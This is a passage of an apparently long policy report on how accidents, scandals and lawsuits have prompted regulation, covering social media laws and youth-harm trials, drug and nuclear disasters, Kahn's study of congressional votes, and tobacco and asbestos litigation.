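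Critics expected the German law to cause mass deletion. In a statement carried by Hiiraan Online (2018), Human Rights Watch said that it turned companies into "overzealous censors". The first figures gave this fear little support. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns for the removal of extremist material, found that Facebook had removed 21.2 percent of the posts reported under the law and Twitter 10.8 percent. These rates can't be compared with the results of the ministries' test, because users also report many legal posts. *Tech Companies Failing To Comply With Germany’s NetzDG Law, Study Finds* describes a later check by the group that was closer to that test. The group reported clearly extremist posts to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which removed 43.5 percent of them, hardly better than Facebook's rate before the law.

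The best-known penalty under the Act was the €2 million fine Facebook received in 2019 for leaving many complaints out of its published count. The robotaxi company Cruise also paid its penalties for failing to report information.

### Christchurch and Molly Russell

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. Twenty days after the attack, Australia, the gunman's home country, passed a law under which companies can be fined up to a tenth of their annual turnover if they do not quickly remove video of murder, terrorism, torture, rape or kidnapping. Individuals can go to prison. The bill passed both houses in two days, without a committee inquiry, shortly before an election.

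Christchurch almost certainly caused the law, because no draft existed before the attack and the Act closely fits its details. But Australia's wait had already ended, since a government commissioner had been able to order platforms to remove cyberbullying aimed at children since 2015. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons within a month of the attack, but its first response to the platforms was the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies. Its law allowing officials to order the removal of such material took effect almost three years after the attack. The gun ban may have come faster because ministers already knew how to write a gun law.

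Britain's Online Safety Act is often linked to Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017. Of the 16,300 Instagram posts she had saved, shared or liked in her last six months, 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. In September 2022 a coroner concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". Executives from Meta and Pinterest had to testify at the inquest, which no British regulator could have required at the time.

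Russell's death was probably not the original cause of the Act. The government had proposed a voluntary code for social media companies in October 2017, a month before she died. It invited 14 companies to talks and only four came. In May 2018 the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, gave the low attendance as a reason to legislate instead. Russell's father did not speak publicly about her case until January 2019. The government published a detailed plan that April and a draft bill in 2021, and the Act became law in October 2023.

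Her case did shape what the law contains. In late 2022 ministers dropped the bill's duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults and kept the duties to protect children. The Act also lets coroners obtain information about a dead child's online activity through Ofcom, the communications regulator, because the Russell family had struggled for years to get it. Platforms have had to comply with the main duties to protect children since July 2025, nearly eight years after the first proposal.

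### The Digital Services Act

A main reason the European Union acted was that its members' laws had begun to diverge; no single scandal or death prompted it. Since 2000, EU law had protected sites from liability for illegal posts they did not know about. Germany's Act encouraged France and Austria to write similar laws, although France's constitutional court struck down most of the French one. Companies now faced different duties in different countries, which the EU's single market is meant to prevent. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the EU adopted it in October 2022.

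The heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it imposed the first fine, €120 million on X (formerly Twitter), partly for withholding data from researchers. Germany has repealed most of its own Act in favor of the European one.

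### Cambridge Analytica and the 2021 documents

Leaks revealed platform practices that American lawsuits could not. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained Facebook data on millions of people without their knowledge. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz, and Facebook's rules at the time let the quiz's maker also collect data on their friends, for a total of up to 87 million people. Facebook had known about this since 2015 and had relied on promises that the data would be deleted.

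Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, testified to Congress for two days, but Congress passed no privacy law. The EU's strict data protection rules took effect in May 2018, but the EU had adopted them in 2016. California did pass a privacy act in June 2018, after a property developer had gathered enough signatures to put a tougher version to a public vote. He withdrew his measure once legislators passed theirs. The Cambridge Analytica scandal helped, since Facebook stopped funding the campaign against the ballot measure that April.

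The penalties came under general laws against deception. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier settlement. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, as Facebook's parent is now called, had broken the state's unfair practices law 43 million times (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). At up to $5,000 per violation, the award was first set at $220 billion. The judge cut it to $25 billion, or about $580 per violation, and Meta said it would appeal. The award came eight years after the leak and imposes no duty on any other platform.

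In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. In one presentation, company researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems, and that on most other issues, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The objection is fair, and surveys of this kind cannot show cause, but the documents established that the company had studied the question and kept the answers private.

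Congress again held hearings, and in February 2022 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed a different bill, 267 to 117. Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) explains the main disagreement. The Senate bill would give platforms a "duty of care" to protect minors from harms such as anxiety caused by compulsive use, while the House bill asks for "reasonable" policies against violence, sexual abuse, drug sales and financial harm. By late August a Senate committee had approved the Senate bill, but the Senate had not scheduled a floor vote.

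Congress did impose one narrow duty on platforms. Under the Take It Down Act of May 2025, they have 48 hours after a request to remove intimate images posted without consent. Like the trafficking exception, the law targets a specific abuse that hardly anyone defends.

### The youth-harm trials

The Haugen documents had more effect in court. State attorneys general opened a joint investigation of Instagram two months after the leak and sued Meta in 2023. Families and school districts also sued, and their lawyers got around Section 230 by attacking the product's design, such as autoplay and endless feeds, rather than what users had posted. By April 2026 the federal litigation included more than 2,400 cases, according to *Verdicts supercharge plaintiffs’ hopes in social media addiction cases* (Murphy, 2026). One judge in Oakland, California, handles all of them, and state courts have many more.

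The first verdicts came on consecutive days in March 2026. A New Mexico jury in a child safety case found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and awarded $375 million. A Los Angeles jury then found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta appealed in July.

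Since then the defendants have mostly paid to avoid jury trials. The states' trial against Meta began in Oakland on August 18, and the company settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. Nearly every state joined the deal, which is worth up to $17.1 billion. Some reports put the total at $18 billion, probably because they include a separate agreement with Texas, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) does.

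According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent changes the settings. An independent auditor will check compliance. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. Meta would then also pay another $5 billion, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). This clause works much like a trigger, but it depends on competitors agreeing rather than on further findings of harm. Meta presumably offered it because a teenager locked out of Instagram at night could otherwise go straight to TikTok.

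The trials have so far led to no statute, and no enacted law appears to cite the verdicts. States such as New York and California restricted addictive feeds for minors in 2024, before the verdicts. Blackburn and Blumenthal did argue for their bill on the grounds that the settlement binds only Meta. Pending legislation also contributed to the settlement, according to the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, who credited both bills pending in California and the evidence emerging at trial (quoted in Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

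Individual cases continue. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that two more teenagers were about to go to trial in Los Angeles in late October. Meta settled with one just before jury selection and with the second two days after it began, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Each settlement keeps a company's documents and executives out of court, so the lawsuits produce less public evidence than their number suggests.

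### Australia's minimum age

Australia went furthest, and acted before any of these verdicts. In November 2024 its parliament required social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Campaigns by parents and a newspaper helped advance the idea, as did competition between state and federal leaders. Parliament passed the bill in about a week and gave the public one day to comment. More than 140 academics signed a statement against the policy. Pursuit's *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents* explains that they wanted platforms to redesign their products instead, and did not dispute that social media does harm.

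The obligation began on December 10, 2025, and within days companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The country has only roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or dormant. Surveys give a better idea of the effect. The regulator, eSafety (2026), questioned children and parents just before the law took effect and again in March and April.

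| Share of children under 16 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The first report covers 803 children aged 10 to 15. Most used social media as often as before, and the regulator blamed weak age checks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). Three months is a short time and the survey has no comparison group, so the small drop could partly reflect children giving answers they think adults want. The evaluation is still better than most, because the regulator collected a baseline before the rule and will follow families for two years. In March the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for possible breaches. The High Court was due to hear two constitutional challenges in November 2026, one from the discussion site Reddit.

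### Insurers and researchers

Insurers gave no warning. Some of Meta's insurers went to court to argue that their policies did not cover the youth-harm suits, but only after the suits were filed, and they were disputing old policies rather than refusing to sell new ones.

Expert reviews also reached different conclusions. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet call social media sufficiently safe for children. That December a committee of the National Academies, which advises the US government on science, found that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health at the population level. These positions are compatible, because research can fail to prove either safety or harm. Legislators in Britain and Australia responded to deaths and public pressure without waiting for researchers to settle the question, while the German ministries measured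 whether companies had kept their promises, which was easier.

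## Accidents as a signal

Scholars of regulation often say that new laws follow disasters. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes this as a commonplace, with examples including Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which eased the way for the American food and drug law of 1906, and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Cortez also holds that it usually takes a tragedy to break regulatory inertia.

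An accident may not end a waiting period, because people have to notice it and blame the technology, and a regulator or legislature then has to respond with a binding rule.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

The 1937 case of Elixir Sulfanilamide fits the claim best. S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee drug company, wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a treatment for streptococcal infections, as a liquid, so its chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, because the law did not require safety tests. It killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The FDA had the power to seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't.

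President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. But Congress had been considering the bill for five years, according to the FDA, and by 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments. The deaths therefore prompted the passage of a bill that was already under way. They look more like the cause of its section on new drugs, which Congress added to prevent a repeat and which ended the wait on untested medicines.

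Other drugs had been killing people while the bill was stalled. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, pointed out that dinitrophenol had caused many deaths and cases of blindness, and that cinchophen, a drug for rheumatism, had killed patients by damaging their livers. Neither drug had led Congress to pass the bill. Those deaths came gradually, whereas the elixir killed its victims within weeks, and every bottle came from one company.

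### Noticing the accident and blaming the technology

Even the elixir deaths were easy to miss. One South Carolina doctor told an FDA inspector that he had given the medicine to five patients and none had died. The inspector asked around town, found a bottle of it on a mill worker's grave, and learned that four of the doctor's patients were dead. The FDA put nearly all of its 239 field staff on the search. A regulator with fewer inspectors would have counted fewer deaths. California's regulators similarly did not know at first that a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

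When the press takes up an accident, its attention is intense but brief. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Kahn (2007) counted newspaper articles about five disasters. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, *The New York Times* published about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills than the amount of oil spilled would predict. Within three years of a disaster, almost no articles about it appeared. Congress lost interest at a similar pace. Witnesses and members mentioned the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant 52 times in hearings during the Congress then sitting, but only three times in the Congress of 1987 and 1988. An agency that needs four years to write a rule will usually finish after public attention has faded.

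People often notice harm before they identify its cause. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors also recommended for morning sickness, was on sale in 46 countries by the late 1950s. When the German pediatrician Widukind Lenz first sent questionnaires to the parents of deformed infants, about 20 percent of the mothers reported taking it. When he then asked about thalidomide by name, half did. Lenz warned the manufacturer in November 1961, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. By the time the drug was off the market, it had caused more than 10,000 birth defects.

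Automated cars had a person in the driver's seat to blame, and investigators of the Tempe crash named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasoned that American reactors had different designs and sturdier containment. This engineering argument was sound, and it also meant that the worst accident in the industry's history required little change in the United States.

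An accident can also count against a technology that did not cause it. Mad cow disease spread because British farmers fed cattle meat-and-bone meal, a practice unrelated to genetic engineering, but AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists it among the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. The list also includes the cloning of Dolly the sheep, so it is hard to know how much either event contributed.

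### How Congress voted after five disasters

Kahn mainly asked whether disasters make legislators more willing to regulate. The five disasters were Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, Exxon Valdez and Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built around a chemical dump, where the authorities declared an emergency in 1978. The data covered 380 votes in the House of Representatives from 1973 to 2002. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had chosen these as each year's important votes and identified the pro-environment side. Fifteen of the votes came soon after one of the disasters and concerned the same problem.

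Kahn compared each representative's votes on those fifteen questions with the same person's votes on other environmental questions in the same year. If a member took the environmental side in 60 percent of the other environmental votes in 1989, for example, the test is whether that member did so more or less often on the oil spill votes. Because this compares members with themselves, a change in who sits in Congress can't produce the result.

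On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the disaster votes. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote, compared with a normal absence rate of 9.8 percent. The main exception was liberal members from the Northeast, particularly those who received little of their campaign money from corporations.

This does not show that disasters put legislators off regulation, because the bills differed too. Environmentalists in Congress saw an opportunity after a disaster and probably asked for more. Sponsors of disaster bills took the environmental side in 73 percent of all votes, compared with 57 percent for sponsors of ordinary environmental bills. When Kahn allowed for the sponsor's record, the gap in support between the two kinds of bill shrank to less than one point and was no longer statistically significant. The disasters seem to have changed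 which proposals reached the floor, but to have had little effect on how members judged a proposal of any given ambition.

The League also leaves out questions on which nearly everyone agrees. It included votes on four amendments to the 1989 oil spill bill, two of them close, but not the final vote, in which the bill passed 375 to 5. Kahn's result is therefore about how far to go, and is little evidence of whether Congress acted at all. In a UCLA press release, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), Kahn stressed that the disasters had not reduced regulation.

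A count of the fifteen votes shows large differences between the disasters.

| Disaster | Votes in the study | Won by the environmental side | What followed in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love Canal, 1978 | 3 | 3 | Superfund, a $1.6 billion program to clean up toxic waste |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 4 | 1 | Stricter operator training and emergency planning |
| Bhopal, 1984 | 1 | 1 | A public register of toxic emissions |
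| Chernobyl, 1986 | 3 | 0 | Little change |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 4 | 3 | Oil Pollution Act of 1990 |

The environmental side won seven of the eight votes on waste, chemicals and oil, but only one of the seven on nuclear power. The register of toxic emissions passed by 212 votes to 211, so the Bhopal disaster could easily have changed nothing.

Kahn's comparison within 1989 would not detect the effect of the Exxon Valdez spill if the spill made members greener on every environmental vote that year. Studies that compare places avoid this problem, and their results are the opposite of Kahn's. *Climate Related Natural Disasters and Voting Behaviour* (Elliott et al., 2022) used 44 years of votes and state-level losses and found that US senators' support for environmental bills rose after climate-related disasters. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies, and Electoral Accountability* (Gagliarducci,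 Paserman and Patacchini) found that members of Congress whose districts had been hit by a hurricane were more likely to support environmental regulation in the following year. Those members also did worse at the next elections, which gives their colleagues a reason not to copy them.

Public opinion can shift without a matching change in law. Galanis et al. (2026) argue that climate disasters can focus beliefs while "defocusing policy output". Three Mile Island is an example of opinion shifting in this way. A month before the accident, 57 percent of Americans favored building more nuclear plants and 30 percent were opposed. A month after it, 46 percent were in favor and 45 percent were opposed. This large shift still left the country evenly divided, and in November 1979 the House rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits by 254 votes to 135.

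### Why some disasters change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this question across earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). Heavy news coverage and extensive damage generally drew more political attention to a problem, but what happened next depended on the politics of the particular field. Birkland contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which did visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock over a law on cleaning up spills, with Three Mile Island, which had intangible effects in a field where people had already taken sides and led to less policy change. That matches the lopsided nuclear votes in Kahn's data.

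Birkland later concluded that governments rarely learn from disasters. The Scholars Strategy Network's profile of his research, *Thomas A. Birkland*, summarizes his argument that many official "lessons learned" reports are "fantasy documents", which officials write hastily and for political purposes. An inquiry after an accident is therefore weak evidence that a rule is coming.

John Kingdon, another political scientist, offered a more general explanation, in which policy changes when three streams meet: a problem that people can no longer deny, a workable solution that experts have already prepared, and favorable politics, such as a new government or a shift in public mood. The opening is brief, and somebody has to be ready to use it. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, applies the model to past disasters. In this model, an accident supplies only the problem. The historian Jan-Henrik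 Meyer similarly writes in *The Political Impact of Environmental Disasters* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, that disasters act as catalysts "only when they encounter a prepared resonance chamber".

The American response to thalidomide shows the three streams meeting, and how much one person can do to bring them together. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertising, but his bill was losing momentum. Thalidomide was not on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it without better safety data. But the company seeking approval had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. Officials linked 17 American births to the drug. In July 1962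 Kefauver alerted the press. Congress passed a revised bill unanimously on October 2, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains that the agency drafted new provisions for the bill to prevent another thalidomide. The controls on drug trials were closely related to the scandal, since companies now had to tell the FDA about planned trials and record who received the drug. Other parts of the law had little to do with it. The law required proof that a drug works, but thalidomide did work as a sleeping pill, and FDA control over advertising came from Kefauver's earlier campaign.

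So the scandal helped pass many provisions that it did not itself justify, and whether that was wise is still disputed. The FDA approved an average of 46 new drugs a year before the amendments and about 16 a year in the decade after. Critics blamed the new requirements, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall they caused, or how many of the missing drugs would have been any good.

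### Three nuclear accidents

Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all involved the same technology and the same international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but only Chernobyl led to treaties.

At Three Mile Island, a cooling failure partly melted a reactor core. The radiation released did too little harm to measure, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film with a similar plot, had opened 12 days earlier. The US regulator tightened its rules, and the industry founded a body to inspect its own plants. Abroad, officials mostly read the American reports and reviewed their own procedures. The IAEA set up a program to review plant safety at a country's request.

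The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected high radiation two days later. About 30 people died within three months, and the World Health Organization has estimated around 9,000 later cancer deaths, though others dispute that figure. Within five months, governments adopted two binding conventions through the IAEA. One requires countries to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident, and the other covers assistance.

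The 2011 Fukushima accident, in which an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems, received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. Internationally, it led to a non-binding action plan.

The Option Space attributes the quick treaties mainly to fallout crossing borders, which gave many governments a shared problem, and to the IAEA already having the Soviet Union as a member and staff who could draft a treaty. Three Mile Island, by contrast, had exposed faults that the United States could fix alone. This explanation is persuasive for Three Mile Island but leaves Fukushima partly unexplained, since the IAEA was still there and some radiation spread beyond Japan. Part of the reason is probably that the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap. Fukushima also did most of its harm within Japan.

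A weak international response to an accident can coincide with drastic national ones. According to AI Impacts, Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum that followed Chernobyl. After Fukushima, Japan shut all of its reactors and later reopened some, while Germany, which had had no accident, decided to close its own permanently.

### Conditions that recur

Three conditions recur in the accidents that led to binding rules: people could trace the harm to a particular cause, an institution that could act already existed, and somebody had a proposal ready. The elixir case met all three. The American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison, the FDA was already policing medicines, and the bill was five years old. Thalidomide and Exxon Valdez also met these conditions.

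The conditions are easier to find in hindsight, because almost any law has an earlier draft. They are also not sufficient. After the Tempe crash, NHTSA had the power to act and a specific recommendation from the NTSB, but it declined to do so.

A ready proposal may be the least necessary of the three. Neither Australia's law on violent video nor the FAA's registration rule for hobby drones was based on an earlier draft, though in both cases an official body already had some power over the field.

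The historical record is also less encouraging for new technologies than it looks, because the United States already licensed nuclear plants and regulated medicines when these accidents happened. The accidents mostly tightened existing rules, and ending a wait-and-see period where no regulatory system exists is harder.

### The four case studies

Genetic testing had no event of this kind before its main rules. In the other three case studies, eight events stand out.

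| Event | Deaths | Binding rule that followed | Role of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone sightings, 2014–15 | 0 | US hobby registration | Likely cause |
| Tesla crash in Florida, 2016 | 1 | None | None |
| Molly Russell's death, 2017 | 1 | UK Online Safety Act | Shaped the content |
| Uber crash in Tempe, 2018 | 1 | None, though Arizona suspended Uber | None |
| Gatwick closure, 2018 | 0 | Wider UK airport zones | Occasion |
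| Christchurch attack, 2019 | 51 | Australian law on violent video | Almost certain cause |
| Cruise crash, 2023 | 0 | None, though California suspended Cruise | None |
| Xiaomi crash, 2025 | 3 | Chinese limits on advertising and updates | Hastened the rules |

Of the five fatal events, one caused a law, two influenced rules that were already on the way, and two led to no rule. The three events without deaths had about as much effect. Only the drone sightings clearly ended a waiting period, since Australia had been regulating platforms since 2015. Eight events are far too few to estimate how often such events lead to rules, but they are enough to reject the idea that regulators act only after someone has died.

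Near misses are more common than deaths, so a regulator can count them and look for a trend. They can also come before serious harm, which gives the regulator time to act. But people can dispute whether a near miss happened, as they did over Gatwick and the FAA's drone reports, whereas arguments about a death are over what caused it.

Where an accident happens may affect regulation more than how many people it kills. Three Mile Island did no measurable harm, but it changed American nuclear regulation more than Chernobyl did.

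## Lawsuits as a signal

Unlike an accident, lawsuits over a product can go on for decades. People who credit "litigation" with a new rule may mean the number of suits or the size of the verdicts, the internal documents that come out in discovery (when each side has to show the other its evidence), or a ruling that changes who is liable. Cigarettes and asbestos help separate these explanations because both industries faced American lawsuits for about half a century while regulators struggled to control the product.

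### Tobacco

By the strict test, lawsuits did not end the wait on cigarettes. The first injury suit was filed in 1954. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed compulsory health warnings. Congress intervened with a weaker law in 1965 (Luff 2015, *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*). It required a mild warning on each pack and stopped both the commission and the states from demanding a stronger one. The wait for a regulator with power over the cigarettes themselves lasted until 2009.

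For most of that time a regulator would have learned very little from the number of suits. By 1992 smokers and their families had filed 813 claims, 23 had gone to trial, and the companies had paid no damages. The companies never settled, and they appealed whenever they lost, because they feared that one payment would lead to many more claims. The law also favored them. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, said that ordinary tobacco was not unreasonably dangerous, and suits nearly stopped for the next twenty years.

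The best-known case of the 1980s also failed. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker with lung cancer, sued in 1983. After she died, a jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court reversed the award, and the family gave up after a mixed Supreme Court ruling in 1992. However, the companies failed to keep the documents from the case secret, and Luff argues that these were very useful to later plaintiffs.

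Many more industry documents became public from 1994. A paralegal at a law firm for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson had copied more than 4,000 pages of the company's files, and some of them reached members of Congress. Mississippi sued the industry that summer to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and the other states followed. Minnesota's settlement required the companies to put millions of documents in two public depositories, according to UCSF's *Litigation Documents*. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* puts the total released through tobacco litigation at over 47 million pages.

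These documents mattered to the FDA because its statute defines a drug partly as a product "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency therefore had to show what cigarette makers intended nicotine to do, and company files were the obvious proof. The files probably did not give the agency the idea of regulating nicotine as a drug, since its commissioner, David Kessler, had raised it in February 1994, before newspapers reported on the leaked files that May. The FDA proposed its rule in August 1995 and finished it a year later. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck it down because Congress had never given the agency the power to regulate tobacco.

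Congress granted the power in June 2009, and a lawsuit clearly shaped the law. The federal government had sued the companies for racketeering in 1999. In 2006 the judge found that they had sold "light" cigarettes as safer while knowing that smokers inhaled more deeply to make up for the lost nicotine. The judge barred them from using such words, and the 2009 Act cites that ruling in its findings and restricts the same kind of wording. Politics had more influence on the timing. The House had passed a similar bill in 2008, but President Bush threatened to veto it. President Obama signed the new one five months after taking office.

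The size of the verdicts seems to have mattered least, and a regulator who reacted to headline verdicts would have been reacting mostly to awards that were never paid. In 2002 a Los Angeles jury ordered Philip Morris to pay one smoker $28 billion in punitive damages. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, the jurors multiplied a typical $1 million award by 28,000 because they estimated that only one in 28,000 Californians harmed by tobacco ever sues. The judge cut the award to $28 million. A Florida jury's punitive award of $144.8 billion was overturned on appeal. *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States* reports that plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 cases that went to a verdict between 1995 and 2005, but had collected money in only seven, $115 million in total.

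### Asbestos

Asbestos suits succeeded much earlier and in far greater numbers. In 1973, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a federal appeals court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn an insulation worker about the dangers of asbestos dust. Workers' compensation laws generally stopped employees from suing their own employers, so the right to sue the manufacturer was valuable. According to *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), about 730,000 people had filed claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organizations by the end of 2002, at a cost of more than $70 billion.

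As with cigarettes, the first binding rules did not result from the lawsuits. The federal government limited workers' exposure to asbestos dust in 1971 and 1972, before the *Borel* ruling. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the same appeals court that had decided *Borel* threw out most of the ban. The judges held that the EPA had failed to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, which the 1976 law on toxic substances required.

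Congress removed that obstacle only in 2016. A lawyer quoted in the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Tracing the Path to Progress* says Congress strengthened the EPA's powers so that the agency could finally ban asbestos and other toxic substances. The EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the main commercial type of asbestos, in March 2024. Chemical companies called the rule too strict, while a union and health groups called it too weak. The appeals court dismissed all the challenges on November 19, 2026. Engelhardt (2026), writing for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, explained that no challenger had shown that the rule injured it. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the 1976 law to survive an appeal.

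| | Tobacco | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 813 by 1992 | About 730,000 by 2002 |
| Companies start paying large sums | Late 1990s | 1970s and 1980s |
| First federal attempt to control the product itself | 1996 | 1989 |
| Court strikes it down | 2000 | 1991 |
| Congress supplies the missing power | 2009 | 2016 |
| Years between the court's decision and the new law | 9 | 25 |

More lawsuits did not bring a faster remedy. Asbestos had roughly 900 times as many claims as the other case, yet Congress took almost three times as long to fix the law. Both agencies failed the first time because they lacked the legal power to do what they wanted, and injury claims could not give them that power.

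### Do suits prompt rules or replace them?

The economist Kip Viscusi, quoted by Luff, wrote in 2002 that where no regulations exist for a product, litigation can fill the gaps and "stimulate regulatory activity". The FDA's use of company documents fits that view. *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*, a case study of New South Wales, also supports it. Most interviewees said that earlier court cases had stirred public debate and made some politicians more receptive to lobbying. They were less sure about recent cases. In 2001 a bar worker with throat cancer won damages over secondhand smoke, but one campaigner admitted that the case had not achieved what they all hoped for. The state did not ban smoking throughout the indoor areas of pubs and clubs until 2007.

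The same interviews support the opposite view, that lawsuits take the place of rules. Some pubs and clubs had gone smoke-free voluntarily because they feared being sued, so a law had less to change. Asbestos is a larger example. American consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year in the early 2020s. Most of the fall came before the 1989 ban, and consumption was already very low when Congress acted in 2016. Exposure limits and bad publicity also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the suits.

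The tobacco settlement of November 1998 looked even more like legislation. The companies agreed to pay 46 states $200 billion or more over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and close their lobbying organization, the Tobacco Institute. Since they could raise prices to cover the payments, the settlement worked much like a cigarette tax that no legislature had passed. Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues describe it as regulation by litigation in *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists*, with state attorneys general and private trial lawyers acting as policymakers.

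Luff defends this by arguing that the courts did better than Congress, which had exempted tobacco from one health law after another. The record on information supports that, but the suits were a weak substitute for regulation. Luff estimates that they will make the industry pay only about a twentieth of what smoking costs society. Carroll and colleagues found that only 42 cents of each dollar spent on asbestos litigation reached the claimants, and the rest went to lawyers and other costs.

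Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, see the courts as the fallback when rules are missing. Their example is the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student in 1988 that spread within a day to between 5 and 10 percent of the computers on the internet. Prosecutors won a conviction against the student under a 1986 law, but the security weaknesses remained. The case shows that a court can punish an offender without removing the hazard. It is weaker evidence that the prosecution delayed security rules, since nobody was close to writing any.

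Tobacco poses the same problem for the claim that lawsuits let legislatures wait longer. Congress left cigarettes out of its 1976 toxic substances law when hardly anyone was suing, so it did not need lawsuits as an excuse to wait.

Companies facing many suits may also seek a statute themselves, to limit the suits. In June 1997 the tobacco companies agreed with the state attorneys general to pay several hundred billion dollars and accept FDA authority. In return they wanted immunity from class actions and punitive damages, and a limit of $5 billion a year on what they would pay in other cases, which only Congress could grant. Health campaigners pressed for more money and less protection, so the Senate's bill raised the payments to $516 billion and dropped the immunity. The companies withdrew their support, and the bill died in 1998. The settlement that November left smokers free to sue, but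 it did not include FDA authority, which Congress did not grant until 2009.

Some requests of this kind succeed quickly. In 1987, while the Cipollone case was pending, New Jersey passed a law that defeated part of the claim. Section 230 became law nine months after the Prodigy ruling. In 1986, vaccine makers obtained a federal compensation scheme that moved most claims out of the ordinary courts. Asbestos companies were less successful, and at least 15 reform bills had failed in Congress by 2005. One common proposal was to replace the suits with a fund, which required deciding how much each of thousands of defendants should pay.

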